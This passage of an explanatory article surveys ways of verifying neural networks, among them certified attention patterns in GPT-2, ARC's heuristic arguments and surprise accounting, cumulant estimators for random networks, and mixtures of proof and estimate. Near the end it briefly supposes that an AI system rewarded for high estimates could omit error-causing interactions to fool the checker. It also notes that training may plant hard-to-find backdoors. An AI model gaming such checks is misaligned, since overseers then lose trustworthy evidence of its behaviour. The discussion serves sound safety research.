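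Their method uses the fact that attention shares add up to one. In one of their examples, the first token's share is between 0.5 and 0.7, the second's is between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third's is between 0.2 and 0.4. The ranges alone would allow the first two tokens to tie at 0.5. But the first token has at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.2, so the second can have at most 0.3. The first token's share is therefore always at least 0.2 larger than the second's.

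The method works on much larger models than any compact proof does. The table shows how often Zhang and colleagues could certify that the same token keeps the most attention in models from OpenAI's GPT-2 family. They also searched for changes that would give another token the most attention. The share of cases in which this search failed is an upper limit on what any method could certify.

| Model and layer | Largest change to each number | Certified | Upper limit | Time per text |
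|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (124 million weights), first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 5 s |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 22 s |
| GPT-2 medium (355 million weights), second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 45 min |

They certified that GPT-2 small's predicted next token stays ahead of the other candidates in 90% of cases when they considered only the 20 leading candidates, and in 40% when they considered the whole vocabulary.

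Only the first-layer results are fully proved. For later layers and the output, the calculation includes an error term that the researchers estimated by sampling and multiplied by a safety factor (2 for the GPT-2 output). They describe all their certificates as sound and found no counterexample in 450 attempts. However, the certificates that rely on this estimate are strong evidence rather than proof, because the sampling could have missed a rare larger error.

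The certificates can separate heads that look alike on individual texts. Kevin Wang and colleagues identified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small as "duplicate-token heads", which attend to an earlier copy of the current token. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences containing a repeated name. With the embeddings unchanged, one head behaved as described in all 60 sentences and the other in 36. When changes of up to 0.0005 were allowed, Zhang and colleagues could certify the first head in all 60 sentences but the second in only one.

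A stable head isn't necessarily an important one, however. In a tiny transformer that looks for repeated tokens, the head with the more stable attention contributed less, because the task requires attention to move when the input changes. Removing heads based on the certificates left an average accuracy of 84.5% under attack, compared with 78.5% for a standard gradient-based method. These averages come from 20 networks with 1,218 weights each, so the advantage may not carry over to large models.

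The main weakness is that the neighbourhoods are so small. Changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest text with one token replaced, so the original is the only real text in each neighbourhood. Zhang and colleagues also tested BERT-tiny, a very small language model, on a more meaningful kind of set, containing five paraphrases of a sentence and every blend of them. Two heads with perfect scores in the small neighbourhoods got different scores on these sets. Such scores are closer to what an interpretability researcher wants to know, but they are still far from a claim about all inputs.

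### Estimates that new information can overturn

Another way to weaken a compact proof is to keep the claim about all inputs but give up certainty. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the first work on compact proofs, favours this approach. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published in 2024 alongside Gross's paper, ARC welcomes the proofs as a starting point but calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal, because they must allow for worst-case errors.

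Proving that no hidden pattern exists is hard throughout mathematics. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, for example, but nearly everyone expects it, because there is no known reason why one digit should be more common than another. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) try to make this kind of reasoning precise in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. A heuristic argument treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a relation between them, and its estimate may then change.

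Suppose a network gives a dangerous answer only when two features are active together. One is active on 1% of inputs and the other on 2%. If nothing is known about how they are related, a proof can establish only that both are active on at most 1% of inputs. A heuristic argument presumes independence and estimates

0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 0.02%.

Now suppose the second feature turns out to be active on half of the inputs where the first is active. The estimate becomes 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5%. The earlier estimate was reasonable given what was known, but it was too low by a factor of 25.

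Interpretability researchers already reason this way informally. ARC gives the example of an image model in which one neuron detects curves and passes the result to a later curve detector. A proof about the later neuron would have to rule out an "anti-curve detector" elsewhere that cancels the signal. Researchers normally assume there isn't one unless somebody finds it.

It is difficult to say which heuristic arguments to accept. Christiano and colleagues want a "heuristic estimator", a general procedure that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess of the quantity. Their main open problem is whether such a procedure can accept the arguments that seem valid while rejecting spurious ones. In the example above, a person could make a dangerous network look safe without saying anything false, by mentioning only relations that lower the risk.

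ARC tried the approach on the largest-number network. Its explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms instead of assuming their worst values. The resulting estimates can be too high, unlike the proved bounds, but ARC reports that they are much closer to the network's true accuracy than any of those bounds.

### Surprise accounting

An estimate needs a different score from a proof. ARC proposes to ask how surprising a network's behaviour remains once someone has given an explanation, and how many unexplained coincidences the explanation itself contains:

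total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

ARC compares the first term to a proof's length and the second to its tightness. It makes sense to add the two terms because both are measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly guessing a fair coin toss. A proof's length and tightness have no common unit.

ARC's worked example is a logic circuit with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE. It has two halves, each made of seven AND and OR gates with NOT gates on some of the connections, and a final gate that combines the halves. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible input combinations, so if each output were a coin toss, getting TRUE for all of them would amount to 256 bits of surprise.

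The simplest explanation is that the last gate is an OR. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four input combinations, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits. Stating the explanation takes one bit, because the gate could have been an AND.

A better explanation compares the two halves. The NOT gates are arranged so that signals in one half tend to be the opposite of the corresponding signals in the other. Describing this pattern takes 15 bits and raises the estimated chance of TRUE only from 75% to about 78%, which barely justifies its length. But wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. Adding this takes seven more bits and shows that one half is the exact negation of the other, so one of them must always be TRUE and no surprise remains.

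| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| … and the NOT gates follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| … and every AND is matched by an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The best explanation here is a proof, but ARC does not require one. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its inputs, treating the outputs as random might be the best anyone could do. If a network has memorised a list of facts, a table of those facts is a good enough explanation unless somebody finds one with a lower total.

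The totals depend on what else the circuit might have been. Noticing the OR gate counts as one bit because ARC considers only AND and OR gates. There are 16 possible functions of two TRUE-or-FALSE inputs, and if all of them had been equally likely, the same observation would have counted as four bits. The alternatives are much less obvious for a trained network. The total also leaves out the computation needed to get from the explanation to a prediction, which is the main thing proof length measures.

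ARC hopes to automate the search for explanations. A program would start with a general explanation containing many adjustable numbers, tune those numbers to reduce the total surprise, and use the result to estimate how the network behaves in unfamiliar situations. ARC expects this would have to happen during the network's training, because training might introduce a backdoor that is very hard to find afterwards.

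### Can reasoning about weights beat sampling?

Heuristic arguments can be judged against sampling. If an estimate derived from a network's weights is less accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation, there is little reason to use it for estimation. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) met this standard for networks with random weights. Wilson Wu, who also led the work on permutation networks, did this project with others at ARC.

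The task is to estimate a network's average output when its inputs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The researchers describe the input distribution with a few summary numbers and calculate how each layer changes those numbers, without running any inputs through the network.

A single neuron shows why this can be efficient. If a neuron's input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the average output of its ReLU is exactly

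1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06, while the formula takes one step.

In a layer with many neurons, the neurons' values also depend on each other. Summary numbers called cumulants describe these relations. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. Matrix multiplication changes cumulants by an exact rule, and the first terms of a series approximate the effect of the ReLU. Tracking higher orders makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation. A layer of 256 neurons has 256³, or almost 17 million, third-order cumulants, although many are duplicates.

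Wu and colleagues tested the method on networks with 256 neurons in each layer. With two hidden layers, sampling would need about 1,000 times as much computation to match the accuracy of the best versions. With four hidden layers, it would need between 10 and 100 times as much. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. They also proved that for any fixed number of layers, a version of the method beats sampling once the layers are wide enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and they expect it to extend to others such as ReLU.

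The method does particularly well on rare events, where sampling is weakest. In one experiment, the researchers estimated how often an output neuron's input would exceed a threshold. With enough computation for about 5,700 random tests, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than about 1 in 5,700. The method's error was under 30% for events 100 times rarer (about 1 in 570,000), and it beat every alternative the researchers tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

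They want to use such estimates in training. A very rare disaster may never occur during ordinary training, so the network never learns to avoid it. Training on an estimate that includes the disaster's probability could reduce the risk without the disaster ever occurring. As a first test, they used such estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates are guaranteed to be accurate only for random weights, and the weights are no longer random once training is under way.

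The restriction to random networks is the largest obstacle. The method relies on weights being unrelated, which is true of a random network, but training creates relations between weights, and these relations are what interpretability researchers want to explain. Wu and colleagues expect that an estimator for trained networks will need information about how training selected the weights. They also do not know whether any method can match sampling for very deep networks or narrow ones. Their method requires a mathematical description of the inputs, which nobody has for ordinary text. Even for random networks, the theorem bounds only the average error over many networks, not the error for any one of them.

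They nevertheless conjecture that reasoning about a network's mechanism can match any other method of estimation, if the reasoner also knows how the network came about. They argue that choosing what to check should never be worse than checking blindly. If the conjecture is right, it would be possible, for example, to estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

Trained networks remain difficult even when they are tiny. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* presented networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple algorithmic tasks, as hard test cases for understanding models completely. The random networks with four hidden layers are much larger, at about 328,000 weights, which suggests that learned structure is a greater problem for these methods than size. Hilton, a co-author of the work on random networks, has since announced a public ARC contest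 to improve the algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

### Proving the structure and estimating the rest

Gross proposes combining the two kinds of argument. He told Filan that one can see heuristic arguments as proofs about the structured parts of a network, together with estimates for the parts that seem random. He called this his personal view and said ARC's was quite different. However, Wu and colleagues suggest something similar for trained networks, treating the weights as a structured component selected by training plus a random component.

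The query-key table in the largest-number network shows what a mixture could gain. A proof can handle the table's main piece directly, which leaves a product of four matrices that look random. If the entries of these matrices were independent, a typical entry of the product would be about 0.17, and the errors in the worst of the 64 rows would differ by about 1. The true difference for the network studied most closely is 1.85, so this estimate is too low by nearly half. But a proof that uses the same small amount of computation has to allow for a difference of 97. Gross's mixture would risk an underestimate like this one to avoid the proof's much larger overestimate.

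Filan suggested a version that assumes nothing about the weights. The checker would compute randomly chosen entries of the product and infer how large the others are. For example, if 300 randomly chosen entries out of 4,096 are all small, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all the entries are large. Because the randomness is in the choice of entries, this conclusion holds even if someone chose the weights to mislead the checker. However, the checker could still miss about 40 large entries, and they might affect exactly the inputs that matter.

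Gross thought this was a great approach and said he had been looking for someone to work on it with. He had started with proofs because mathematicians have long agreed on what counts as one and how to combine them. Estimates are harder to combine because the same matrix can appear in several paths through a network, so the errors in estimates for different paths may be related. Someone has to decide whether those estimates can share a sample. Gross had not worked out these details or measured how much computation the approach would save.

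A mixture would also lose some of the protection that proofs give against cheating, because a false explanation can make an estimate too high. An AI system rewarded for high estimates could leave out the interactions that cause errors, and the presumption of independence would then treat those interactions as absent. Surprise accounting helps if someone has measured the behaviour being explained. Under an explanation that predicts 99.9% accuracy, every mistake adds about 10 bits of surprise, so a network that is right only 90% of the time would give that explanation a very poor score. Surprise accounting does not help with failures that nobody has observed. For those, ARC relies on a thorough search for structure, and it has no general way yet to tell when a search has been thorough enough.

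The table below compares the options. Their resource requirements are not strictly comparable, since some are for a single input and others for a whole distribution. None includes the work of developing the method.

| Approach | Guarantee | Cost | Largest network so far | What it explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Average accuracy on one distribution, with a stated confidence | One forward pass per test | Any network that someone can run | Nothing about the mechanism |
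| Compact proof | Minimum accuracy over all inputs in a distribution | Under two minutes for lists of twenty numbers | One-layer networks with tens of thousands of weights | How the weights produce the answers |
| Provable circuit | The circuit matches the network near chosen images | 3 to 90 minutes per circuit | Small image classifiers | Which parts are enough near those images |
| Certified neighbourhood | A head's attention pattern persists near one text; fully proved only for the first layer | 5 seconds to 45 minutes per text for GPT-2 | GPT-2 medium, 355 million weights | Where a head attends |
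| Heuristic estimate from cumulants | Small average error over random networks, none for a particular network | Up to about 1,000 times less than sampling | Random MLPs with 256 neurons per layer | How each layer changes the distribution of activations |
| Surprise accounting | None; it scores explanations | No figures for trained networks | A worked example with 15 AND and OR gates | Whatever the explanation being scored describes |
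| Proof plus estimate | Proof for the structured part only | Unknown | None | The structured part |
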